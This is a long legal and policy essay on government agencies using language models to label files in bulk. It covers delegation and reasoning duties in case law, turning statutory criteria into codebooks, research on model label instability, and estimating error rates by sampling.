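Together, the decisions create a duty that challengers can rarely enforce by questioning officials. But the 1941 rule protects an official's thinking, and a bulk run usually leaves other evidence. If the logs showed that one person had approved 412 terminations in eleven minutes, a judge would not need to ask what that person had been thinking. The agency also could not rely on a sentence in the letter claiming careful consideration. The Secretary's 1933 order contained one, and Hughes refused to treat it as conclusive, because otherwise an agency could satisfy any procedural requirement by asserting that it had.

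### Outsiders and their advice

A commercial model comes from an outside company, and the law is stricter when an agency shares its power with outsiders than when it relies on its own staff. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the Federal Communications Commission to determine which parts of their networks the established telephone companies had to share, and to consider whether new competitors would be impaired without access. The commission left much of the impairment question to state regulators, who could define the local market largely as they chose.

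In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down a delegation of decisions outside the agency. Officials may normally delegate decisions to subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, but they need affirmative evidence of authority to delegate to anyone outside the agency, public or private. Judge Stephen Williams reasoned that outside delegation makes it less clear who is accountable and that outsiders may pursue their own goals. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023), Matthew Stephenson, who was a law clerk at the time, recalls the earlier case law as a "confusing mess" and credits Williams with giving it order.

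Agencies may still use outside help. Williams cited a federal certifying agency that hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centres and kept the final decision for itself. An agency may also take outside advice, as long as it does not "rubber-stamp" the result. If it does, it cannot defend the decision with a vague claim that someone retained final authority.

The opinion concerned state regulators, so it applies to software only by analogy, and only in part. A model holds no office and has no legal power of its own, so an official who uses one may look more like someone with a calculator than like a commission sending its work to the states. Accountability can stay clear if that official is responsible for the letter. The concern that delegated work will drift from the agency's goals applies better to models. When a prompt leaves a term undefined, the model's training supplies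 a meaning that nobody at the agency chose. The court refused to treat the states' work as fact-finding partly because they could define the market for themselves, and an agency that does not define its criterion gives a model similar freedom.

### From licence points to open judgment

How much freedom the model gets also depends on the question. Some questions are about fixed facts, others require matching a text to a definite test, and the most open-ended require evaluations that no definition settles.

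Illinois replaced an open-ended standard for revoking driving licences with one based on fixed facts. Its statute let officials revoke the licence of a driver whose repeated convictions showed "disrespect for the traffic laws". The state then issued regulations that gave each offence points and required revocation for anyone suspended three times in ten years. A Chicago truck driver named Love already had two suspensions when he qualified for a third by speeding, and he lost his licence without a prior hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Dixon v. Love* (1977). Love had been able to contest each conviction in court, revocation was "largely automatic", and a driver could report a clerical error in writing or request a full hearing afterwards. The justices praised the regulation because objective rules tell drivers what to expect and treat similar drivers alike.

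Ordinary software suits this kind of question best. A language model adds a chance of error to a count that a database can do perfectly, so a model is worth using only when the needed fact is in a scanned letter or a long report.

Disability benefits fall in the middle of the scale. A claimant qualifies only if they can do no substantial work that exists in the national economy. Vocational experts used to identify suitable jobs for the government, and critics accused them of treating similar claimants differently. In 1978 the government replaced much of their testimony with published tables that combine physical ability, age, education and work experience. Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a bad back, lost her claim after an administrative judge found that she could do "light work" and applied the tables.

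In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Social Security disability tables. The number of jobs in the economy does not vary from one claimant to the next, so the agency could settle it once, by rule. The agency still had to determine from evidence how much Campbell could lift, and she could still show that the tables did not fit her.

To find that fact, the hearing judge had to match text to a definite test. The regulations define light work mainly as lifting no more than 20 pounds at a time and frequently lifting or carrying up to 10. One doctor had written that Campbell could return to "light-duty work", while another reported that she could lift and carry only up to 10 pounds. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, noted that the judge never asked whether the first doctor's phrase meant the same as the regulation's. A model could easily make the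 same match on the word "light". It could also help by finding both statements in a thick file and setting them beside the definition for an official to check quickly. But reading the file would not have resolved the conflict between the doctors, and someone needed to ask Campbell what she could lift. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, after considering emotional problems that the first hearing had not explored.

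The agency could rely on the tables' general facts about the job market because it had tested them in a public rulemaking. A less visible risk with a model is that it may apply untested assumptions of its own to every file in the run, for instance that medical transport mostly serves working-age patients.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an open evaluation in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*. DOGE staff asked a language model which Veterans Affairs contracts were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The text of a contract cannot show whether hospital staff could do the work equally well, or what would happen to patients if it stopped. The tool flagged contracts for critical safety equipment, and the employee who wrote its code later admitted the tool made mistakes and said nobody should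 simply act on its output. A model can collect material and set out arguments on each side of such a question, but an official has to weigh them.

An agency can move a criterion along the scale by defining it in advance, as Illinois did. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Thurgood Marshall, stressed the importance of that step in *Dixon*, writing that the Court had not rejected the lower court's view that Illinois needed to hold a hearing before revoking a licence for "disrespect". Love lost because the three-suspension rule made any such finding unnecessary. The van-service director could similarly define "mainly" as more than half of all passenger trips. A director who leaves the word undefined and asks for a yes or no gets a column of answers that look as definite as a points total but are much less reliable.

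### When a prompt is a rule

A definition that settles cases may itself be a rule, and agencies must often give public notice before adopting one. The Arkansas home-care algorithm that found no "foot problems" in an amputee led to litigation on this point. Nurses had set disabled Medicaid patients' hours of care at their discretion until 2016, when the state's Department of Human Services had the algorithm set them instead. Patients who sued alleged that the algorithm had cut their care by 43 percent on average. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour after the trial court found that they were likely to win.

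That ruling was only preliminary. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen held that the department had not given adequate public notice and barred it from using the formula until it had properly adopted the rules (*DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018). The department proposed an emergency rule that authorised the same method, and legislators approved it within the week. The trial court blocked that rule too and held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court found that the department had adopted the emergency rule lawfully (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia, 2019).

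The patients had won because the department gave inadequate notice of its rule, but the department could still adopt the same method again by emergency rule. While the appeal over the original rule was pending, the department adopted a new one and the trial court lifted its ban, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The dispute disrupted the programme. At one point during the litigation, 870 applications sat unprocessed and 1,360 of the 8,800 people in the programme were due for an annual assessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department would probably have saved time by explaining the formula publicly at the start.

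A prompt resembles the Arkansas formula when it adds something to the statute and nobody may depart from the result. The van-service prompt repeats Congress's words, so a challenger would have trouble identifying a new standard in it. If the employee added "count only passengers over 65", the prompt would set an eligibility limit that Congress had not. If every "No" then produced a letter, that limit would bind the 3,000 recipients as firmly as a regulation. A prompt used only to decide which files a reviewer opens first neither adds to the statute nor fixes the result, so it would not normally require public notice.

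Federal law is looser than the Arkansas case might suggest, because it exempts grants, benefits and rules that merely interpret a statute from notice and comment. The van agency could probably add its age limit without inviting comments, unless another statute or its own regulations required them, but it would still have to publish the limit. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court barred the Bureau of Indian Affairs from denying assistance under an eligibility limit that appeared only in an internal manual. A prompt saved in one employee's chat history is even harder for the public to find than that manual.

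### Whether a person has to reason

Lawyers disagree about whether a person must still reason through the result when an agency has the right official, a definite test and a published rule. Jordan Ascher and John Lewis of Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that courts can plausibly read the APA to require substantive human involvement. They were responding to plans to use AI to draft or repeal regulations, including a DOGE proposal that allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated repeal.

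Courts have long required agencies that use mathematical models to explain their assumptions and defend the method if someone challenges it. Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose the model, wrote the prompt and checked the outputs. This is their strongest argument, and it readily applies to bulk determinations. However, an agency could meet this requirement by thinking about the tool, without anyone considering each file.

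Ascher and Lewis's argument from deliberation would require more. The APA allows an agency to issue a rule only after considering the material the public submits, and they conclude that Congress expected officials to reason through the problem themselves. That provision covers rulemaking, though, and a letter ending one grant is an order. *State Farm* applies to both rules and orders, but *Dixon* suggests that officials who do the reasoning when they write a rule need not repeat it for each driver.

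*Dixon* also weakens Ascher and Lewis's suggestion that using a model may amount to unlawful prejudgment because software cannot change its mind. The Illinois points system could not either, but the Court approved it because the facts left nothing to weigh. The objection is much stronger when there is something left to weigh, as in the Veterans Affairs contracts. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave less extreme uses of AI for later.

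Coglianese sees no general bar to using a model. He argues that an agency can justify a tool by validating it, which means showing by measurement that it does the job reliably. If the tool outperforms people, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. Validation requires many similar decisions, but the Environmental Protection Agency sets basically one national ozone standard. So when ChatGPT recommended lowering it from 70 to 60 parts per billion, nobody could check the advice by counting how often such answers are right. Officials would have to study the consequences of the change, as they do now.

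Unlike the ozone decision, a bulk determination repeats the same kind of judgment many times, which helps an agency test a model. But testing requires someone who knows the right answers for a sample of files, and experienced officials might disagree about which contracts directly support patient care. Coglianese contrasts narrow tools with general-purpose chatbots. A language-model classifier falls between them because it is a general model with a narrow assignment, so an agency would have to validate the particular model and prompt on the kind of file it means to sort.

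Good average accuracy would not settle every case either, since Campbell could still try to show that the tables did not fit her. And *Heckler* held only that the government could reasonably choose the tables over experts, not that an agency must use a superior tool.

Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both quote an older court statement that responsibility for a policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer", and neither would accept officials passing on a chatbot's answer unexamined. They would probably disagree about a tool that had proved more accurate than the staff. Coglianese would accept its measured accuracy as justification for using it, while Ascher and Lewis would still expect officials to deliberate.

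Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considered several possible grounds for one, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. He found none sufficient and instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision." His argument is a useful warning against assuming that a human signature protects people, since a tired examiner can be as unreliable as software.

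Huq's remedy, calibration, fits risk scores better than labels. A score is calibrated if, among people given a 30 percent risk of missing a court date, about 30 percent miss it. A "No" on a van service's file has no probability attached, and no later event reveals whether it was correct. Huq was also asking which rights the law should recognise, but an agency has to follow existing statutes, many of which name the official who decides.

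*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) may offer the most usable advice for an agency planning a bulk run. The essay compares models with junior staff whose work a manager must review, and its author recommends against using an output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can verify that a rule fits one named case, but would struggle to verify that it fits all relevant precedent.

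Definite questions pass this test more easily. A reviewer can find the table of passengers' ages in a van service's report within minutes, whereas deciding whether a hospital could manage without a contract takes about as long with the model's label as without it. Checking all 412 flagged van services at ten minutes each would take about 69 hours, which two people could finish in the week the employee had. The comparison with junior staff has limits because, as the essay acknowledges, models lack a human worker's judgment and professional accountability. In *Morgan*'s terms, a model may help with the sifting, but nobody can hold it responsible for what it missed.

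### A letter that nobody decided to send

An Australian tax case raised the more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter that no one had thought through was a decision at all. In 2014 a tax officer entered information into a template system, which produced a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, from a taxpayer named Pintarich. He paid it, but the tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

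In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so the letter expressed a decision that nobody had made. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal concept of a decision must change as computers make more decisions, and that people should be able to rely on what an official letter tells them. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

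The majority's approach prevents a template error from costing the public money. That concern is reasonable, but Pintarich had done exactly what the letter asked. The approach is more awkward when a letter withdraws an entitlement. The government could argue that there was no decision for a court to review, and the recipient could reply that, without a decision, the entitlement had not lawfully ended.

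American law mostly avoids this puzzle, because the finality test in *Bennett v. Spear* does not depend on what anyone was thinking. The van service could sue even if no official had read the file, and the court would count the lack of human thought against the agency when examining its reasons.

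## Turning the legal criterion into instructions a model can apply

The van-service prompt repeated Congress's phrase about "mainly" carrying older or disabled passengers, which doesn't specify whether to count people or trips, at what age a passenger is old, or what to conclude from a report that gives no figures. A new grants officer would ask about these points, but the model returned an answer for all 3,000 files. Nobody at the agency knows which reading it used or whether it used the same one throughout.

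### From statute to label

Social scientists face this difficulty whenever they count protests or measure poverty. They have to turn a loose idea into a procedure that sorts cases, then ask how well the results match the idea. Construct validity is the degree to which a label measures the concept that its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer systems, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, extended it to generative AI. They separate the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instrument and the individual measurements. The van agency's instrument has two written parts, which makes five steps:

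1. The statutory concept is the phrase Congress enacted, with every meaning a reader might reasonably give it.
2. The precise version picks one of those meanings, such as "passengers who were 60 or over, or disabled, made more than half of all trips last year".
3. The codebook turns that sentence into working rules, with definitions, exclusions and examples.
4. The prompt gives the model the codebook, the file and the list of permitted labels.
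5. The label is the measurement for one van service.

The employee went straight from the first step to the fourth. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Wallach and her co-authors, argues that separating the levels lets people with different expertise help debate the concept. At an agency, a lawyer and a grants officer could argue about the second step without knowing anything about language models.

A label can also be consistent without being valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links validity to systematic errors and reliability to random ones. A classifier that answered "No" whenever a report lacked the word "senior" would be reliable, but its answers would depend on the manager's word choice, a factor that Congress did not intend the agency to consider.

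### Whether the model uses the definition it receives

A written definition helps only if the model applies it. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) tested small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on three codebooks that political scientists had written for human readers. The codebooks covered protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. Labels were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of a category's members and wrongly includes few others. The best scores without extra training were 0.65 for protests, 0.57 for violence and 0.21 for manifestos.

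Their other tests showed why the scores were low. In one, they added a rule that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, then added a sentence about elephants to some documents. The models often failed to apply the exclusion consistently. In another, they paired each category name with a different definition, and accuracy fell because the models relied on the names. One model labelled a sentence on education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook entry for welfare explicitly excluded education. After the researchers had removed everything from each entry except the name and definition, removing the definition too improved the score.

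In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the swap on the same three subjects, with ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents for each subject. Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions between 3 and 13 percent of the time. More often it gave the label that the original codebook would have assigned. Training the model further on human-labelled examples raised its ordinary scores but strengthened the old pairing of names and definitions. An agency that trains a classifier on ten years of past decisions and then changes its definition could likewise get labels that reflect the old policy. The swap is an artificial test, though, since no agency would deliberately define "riot" under the heading "assassination".

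Larger models also tended to use their own sense of a word. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how well nine models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, could find toxic comments. Definitions, examples and automated prompt improvement corrected only 34.8 percent of the errors the models made when given only the task's name. A definition from the wrong dataset shifted the labels but did not lower the models' stated confidence. An official therefore cannot find a bad definition by looking for low confidence scores.

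The newest models do better. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on six contested concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. Each model labelled the same texts under competing published definitions and under paraphrases that changed a definition's wording but not its rules. Swapping definitions changed more labels than paraphrasing did for every concept and every model. For protest, swapping changed 39.5 to 47.1 percent of labels, while paraphrasing changed 5.6 to 12.0 percent.

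The label changes often followed the definitions. For example, all three models counted a demonstration by about a dozen people outside a high school as a protest under a definition that required three participants but not under one that required 50, and each cited the minimum of 50 in its rationale. But the models sometimes applied related definitions inconsistently. One definition of assassination was the same as another except that it also required the target to have died, so any text that met the stricter version also met the looser one. Yet each model gave a different label under the looser version to between 4.5 and 9.6 percent of the texts it accepted under the stricter one.

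### Rewording, repeating and updating

Even a precise definition can be worded in different ways, and the wording can change a model's answers. Mamaev and colleagues found that paraphrases changed between 1.4 and 22.2 percent of labels, depending on the concept and the model. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 models that grade text and found that rewording the request lowered agreement on all four of its tasks, even after allowing for how often each model gave different answers to the same request.

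Answers to legal questions can depend on wording too. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts, such as whether a navigation system left in a car is an "accessory". It posed each scenario in nine forms, including "yes or no", "no or yes", a negated question and a multiple choice. Slight changes in form could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the answers also varied with the model's family and size. Several of the forms used negation, which language models have long handled badly, and the models were older than those an agency would buy now. But the insurance questions have the same structure as the van question, a short definition applied to a short set of facts.

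Running the same prompt again can also change the answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They asked each question 20 times in identical words, with the settings that should minimise randomness. The answer about who should win varied on 10.6 percent of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0 percent for GPT-4o and 50.4 percent for Gemini 1.5. The reasoning model o1, which does not allow the same settings, gave varying answers on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them; the answers gave different weight to the same arguments.

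Those questions were deliberately hard, and more recent models are more consistent, though their answers still vary. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment about an argument's persuasiveness in all three runs 89.8 percent of the time. When Mamaev and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 on 182 labels, 8.2 percent changed. At that rate, a second run of the van programme would change about 246 of the 3,000 labels. The real figure would probably be lower, because the researchers included borderline texts on purpose. But each change from "Yes" to "No" could end an award that the previous day's run would have left alone, which is uncomfortably close to the coin flip in *Judulang*.

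The model itself can also change. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested eligibility rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". GPT-5.4's score on one set of insurance scenarios rose from 96.6 to 100 percent between March and April 2026, although the model's name, the prompt and the test stayed the same. An agency that had validated the March version would not have known it was now using a different one. All three researchers work for Aethis, which sells a competing rule-based product, so they have a reason to stress the drift.

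The same paper shows that repeating a prompt can fail to catch errors. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers on 7 of 68 scenarios about spacecraft certification. It got all seven wrong again in each of ten reruns, so majority voting would have confirmed every error. A revised prompt that told the model to consider exemptions separately cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. Most of the original failures had disappeared by April. Rerunning a batch under two or three wordings is still worth the small effort because it identifies files whose labels depend on chance, though files that get the same label each time may still be wrong.

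### A codebook entry for the van programme

Suppose the employee had used an even looser prompt, "Does this service relate to older or disabled people?", which copies the form of the undefined DEI question in the humanities case. Halterman and Keith recommend a layout for codebook entries that people and models can both read, with a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what counts and what does not, and examples. An entry for the van programme could follow it:

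- Definition: In the last reporting year, passengers who were 60 or over, or disabled, made more than half of the service's passenger trips.
- What counts: Each boarding is one trip. A disabled passenger counts at any age. A passenger who is both old and disabled counts once.
- What does not count: Leave out paid attendants and any trips that another operator ran. Do not infer who the passengers are from wheelchair lifts, senior discounts, destinations or the name of the service.
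- Borderline cases: If the report gives passengers' ages for at least nine months, use those months. If it gives only the number of registered riders, choose "Not enough information".
- Labels: Choose "Yes" if the figures show more than half. Choose "No" only if the figures show half or less. Otherwise choose "Not enough information".
- Evidence: Copy the figures and give the page number.

Three invented files show the difference.

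| File | "Relates to" prompt | Codebook entry | Rule that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dialysis service whose table of ages is missing from the export | No | Not enough information | A "No" needs figures |
| An airport shuttle with wheelchair lifts and a senior discount, where older or disabled passengers make 9 percent of trips | Yes | No | Equipment and discounts are not evidence of who rides |
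| A county service where 60 percent of registered riders are over 60 but commuters make most of the trips | Yes | No | The entry counts trips, not people |

The first two changes correct mistakes, but the third follows from an interpretation of the statute that a lawyer for the county service would challenge.

With a "Not enough information" label, the agency knows which services to ask for missing figures. In the protest experiments, Mamaev and colleagues let models answer "indeterminate" when a text lacked a fact that the definition required, and the models did so for between 8.6 and 63.2 percent of texts, depending on the definition. A yes-or-no format forces a decision on every such file. In the van run, most of them would get a "No", and services would lose their awards because of a faulty export.

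The entry also turns most of the task into finding numbers. The model can copy the two figures and a spreadsheet can compare them, which removes one opportunity for error and lets an official check the figures against the page. Simpson and colleagues propose a similar division, in which a language model drafts rules from the legal text and a conventional program applies them. They acknowledge that the result is only as good as the drafted rules, but people can review a rule once, before it affects anyone.

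An agency can test an entry before running it. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, suggest that a codebook is complete enough when two experts, working separately and using only the codebook, agree almost every time. Few codebooks would pass this test. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe one for classifying how politicians claim credit after European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original coders were evidently relying on part of the definition that the text left out. Experienced van-programme staff may likewise know how the agency has always treated attendants, and a prompt that omits this knowledge will not reproduce their practice.

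Tai and Li also offer a way to sort disagreements between a model's labels and human ones. A reviewer reads five to ten of the disputed documents beside the codebook and decides which of four things went wrong:

- The rule is clear and the model misapplied it.
- The rule is clear and the human label is wrong.
- The rule is vague or contradicts itself, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The codebook is silent, and only a new substantive rule would settle the case.

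They reword the codebook only for the third kind, and test the new wording on documents not used in the diagnosis. On the Pakistani violence and European summit codebooks, the revisions reduced the errors they targeted. Some revisions helped both models they tried, and others helped only one. For an agency, the fourth kind matters most. Whether to count trips or people is a decision about the programme, so it belongs to the official whom Congress put in charge, and an employee who decides it while editing a prompt is making law without authority.

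### What the model has to see

A model can't apply a definition if the file lacks the facts it requires. In the fake-news part of the Mamaev experiments, the texts were single sentences, but some definitions depended on facts about the outlet that had published them. Claude Sonnet 5, which received the texts in batches of up to 50, usually gave every text in a batch the same label. When the researchers resubmitted one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude". An agency should therefore submit one file at a time. It should also check beforehand that a person could answer the question from the text the model will get.

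Summaries are risky because whoever writes them has already decided what matters. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme condensed each appeal into five paragraphs. The three main models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 percent of answers but with the court on only 46 to 54 percent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have tilted each question towards one side, whereas the judges had read the full record. They also suggest that similar training may lead the models to similar answers, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. In the humanities case the model saw only a short project description, so even with a careful definition of DEI it would have had few facts to apply it to.

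Sending everything also has a drawback. Halterman and Keith note that language models can struggle with long inputs even when the text fits within the permitted length, and a longer codebook adds to that length. The van agency could reasonably send the complete annual report, including tables, and leave out unrelated correspondence. If the agency prefers to extract relevant pages first, it should test the extraction separately, since a missing page has the same effect as the employee's faulty export.

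The model also needs the correct version of the law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether models apply the version of a statute that governed at the relevant time. All nine configurations in its main comparison scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old one. The gap persisted in the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, and more computation did not reliably close it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.406 on old-law cases at its lowest effort setting and 0.329 at its highest. Many grants run for years under the terms in force when the agency awarded them. The codebook should therefore include the dated text that governs each award, so that the model does not rely on its memory of the statute.

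### *Loper Bright* and the limits of a better model

An agency can do all of this well and still have chosen the wrong definition. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's view, especially if it dates from around the time the law was passed and has stayed consistent, but they don't have to follow it. A reading that first appeared in a recent prompt would therefore carry little weight.

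The county service in the third row of the table could argue that "passengers" means people. If the court agreed, every label that depended on counting trips would rest on a legal error, however accurately the model had applied the codebook. An agency whose prompt did not define the term would be in an even weaker position, because it would have no reading to defend. Its lawyers would have to come up with one during the litigation, and courts do not accept reasons devised after the fact.

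*Loper Bright* applies to only some lines of a codebook. Courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can give an agency discretion by authorising it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". If the van statute told the agency to define "older", the agency could choose the age of 60, subject to review under *State Farm*. The rule that a "No" needs figures concerns evidence, so courts would review it deferentially too. It would help to mark the entries that interpret the statute and have a lawyer approve them before the run.

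A model's own sense of "mainly" may be unreliable evidence of what the word ordinarily means. Judges look for ordinary meaning, and Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta has suggested that language models might help, after asking them about "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. But when Purushothama and colleagues compared models' answers to insurance questions with those of 1,338 American English speakers, the match was moderate at best and depended on how the question was phrased. An agency or a party to a lawsuit could therefore choose the wording that gave the answer it wanted.

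*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) provides the strongest evidence for trusting newer models with legal tests. Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 which state's law governed the damages in a car-accident case that 61 federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Some versions of the case used a fixed rule, the law of the place of the accident, and others a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, and only older models without extended reasoning did worse than the judges.

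The impressive result undercuts any claim that models cannot apply legal standards. But the experiment's designers set up the looser standard to have one right answer, the state where both parties lived, and supplied the cases that pointed to it. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the law was so clear, and suggest that some judges may have been using the discretion a standard allows. The van employee's prompt included no such materials, and "mainly" has more than one reasonable reading, so even a model that follows instructions perfectly would need to be told which reading to apply.

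Halterman and Keith used a simulation to show what happens when a codebook leaves out part of a definition. In their simulated data, peaceful protests had a small positive effect on an outcome and violent ones had a strong negative effect. The simulated researchers wanted to study only peaceful protests. One codebook excluded violence and the other did not mention it. Each of the 250 simulated studies combined 10,000 model labels with 1,000 expert labels and applied a standard statistical correction for the model's mistakes. With either codebook, a more accurate model gave a tighter estimate. The estimates centered on the true value with the complete codebook but on the wrong value with the incomplete one, because the expert labels used for the correction followed the same incomplete codebook.

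Real definitions can produce equally large differences. When Mamaev and colleagues gave their three models the same 3,249 texts, the share labelled as protests ranged from 5.5 to 72.0 percent. The share varied more between definitions than between models, and all three models ranked the definitions in the same order from strictest to loosest. As models become better at following definitions, the choice of definition has more effect on the outcome.

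A capable model can still help with the drafting. An official can ask it to list the points a criterion leaves open, or give the same files to several models and study the ones they disagree on. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement between models to choose where experts should spend their time. Models then revised the codebook using the experts' input, and the revised version produced better labels than a codebook that experts had refined over months. The paper warns that a codebook tuned for models may be harder for people to use. That is a serious drawback for a government agency, because the van services have to know what standard they failed and a judge has to decide whether it is the one Congress enacted.

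## Measuring error and judging whether it is tolerable

Once an agency has settled its definition, it can find out how often a model misapplies it by having people read some of the same files. The budget office's memorandum requires agencies to test a model before deploying it for high-impact uses, but nobody tested the labels before the humanities terminations. Test results are easy to misread, because a model can label almost every file correctly and still be wrong about a third of the people it flags.

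### One run of 50,000 files

A hypothetical federal programme helps 50,000 households pay for home repairs, on condition that the owner lives in the house. The files hold inspectors' notes, letters and utility bills, and a model flags each file in which the owner seems to live elsewhere. The agency doesn't know it, but 5,000 of the households, or 10 percent, are truly ineligible, meaning that a careful official who applied the approved codebook to the whole file would find them ineligible. If the codebook is wrong about the statute, a model with a perfect score repeats the same error.

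A flag on an ineligible household is a true positive, and a flag on an eligible one is a false positive. An ineligible household that the model does not flag is a false negative, and an eligible one that it does not flag is a true negative. The model's sensitivity, the share of ineligible households that it flags, is 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of eligible households that it does not flag, is 95 percent.

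| | Truly ineligible | Truly eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the file | 4,500 | 2,250 | 6,750 |
| Model leaves it alone | 500 | 42,750 | 43,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

The model is right about 47,250 of the 50,000 files, an accuracy of 94.5 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged files that are truly ineligible, is 4,500 out of 6,750, or 67 percent, so one letter in three would go to a household that qualifies. An official who hears only the accuracy figure may expect about one letter in twenty to be wrong. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most households are eligible, so even a program that flagged nobody would be 90 percent accurate.

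Precision also depends on how common ineligibility is, even when the model stays the same:

| Share of households truly ineligible | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 900 | 2,450 | 27 percent |
| 10 percent | 4,500 | 2,250 | 67 percent |
| 30 percent | 13,500 | 1,750 | 89 percent |

An agency therefore can't rely on a precision figure from a vendor's brochure or from a pilot on a different mix of files. On a test set with equal numbers of eligible and ineligible households, this model would have a precision of 95 percent. To reach 95 percent on the real files with the same sensitivity, the model's specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99.5 percent.

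The F1 score from the codebook experiments combines precision and sensitivity into one number, which hides the difference between them. This run has an F1 of 0.77. A more cautious model with 90 percent precision and 67 percent sensitivity would have the same F1, but an agency using it to decide whose payments to cut off would mistakenly flag only about 370 eligible households instead of 2,250.

### Checking a sample of the flags

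In practice the agency sees only the 6,750 flags. It can estimate precision by drawing 300 of them at random and having staff read each file in full. If staff confirm 200, the estimate is 66.7 percent. The usual 95 percent interval adds and subtracts 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share confirmed and n is the number of files checked. Here that is 5.3 percentage points, for a range of about 61 to 72 percent. Across the whole run, roughly 1,900 to 2,600 flagged households are probably eligible.

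At ten minutes a file, checking 300 files takes 50 hours. A sample of 30 would take five hours, but if 20 were confirmed, the interval would run from about 50 to 84 percent. A sample of 1,200 would cut the margin to 2.7 points. The sample has to be random, so it can't be the first 300 rows of a spreadsheet sorted by state.

The ordinary confidence interval assumes that the agency fixed the number of files in advance. If the agency instead checks files in batches and stops when the error rate looks good, it is more likely to report a rate that is low by luck. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method for monitoring results as they arrive and stopping once the estimate is precise enough. Most agencies would find it simpler to choose 300 files in advance and read them all.

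Staff can't use a sample of flagged files to estimate how many ineligible households the model missed. For that, they have to sample the 43,250 files it did not flag, where only about one in 86 is ineligible. A random sample of 300 would include three or four ineligible households, too few for a reliable estimate. The lack of a reliable estimate is a smaller problem for households facing a letter than for the programme's budget, although a recipient who loses money may fairly complain that similar households kept theirs.

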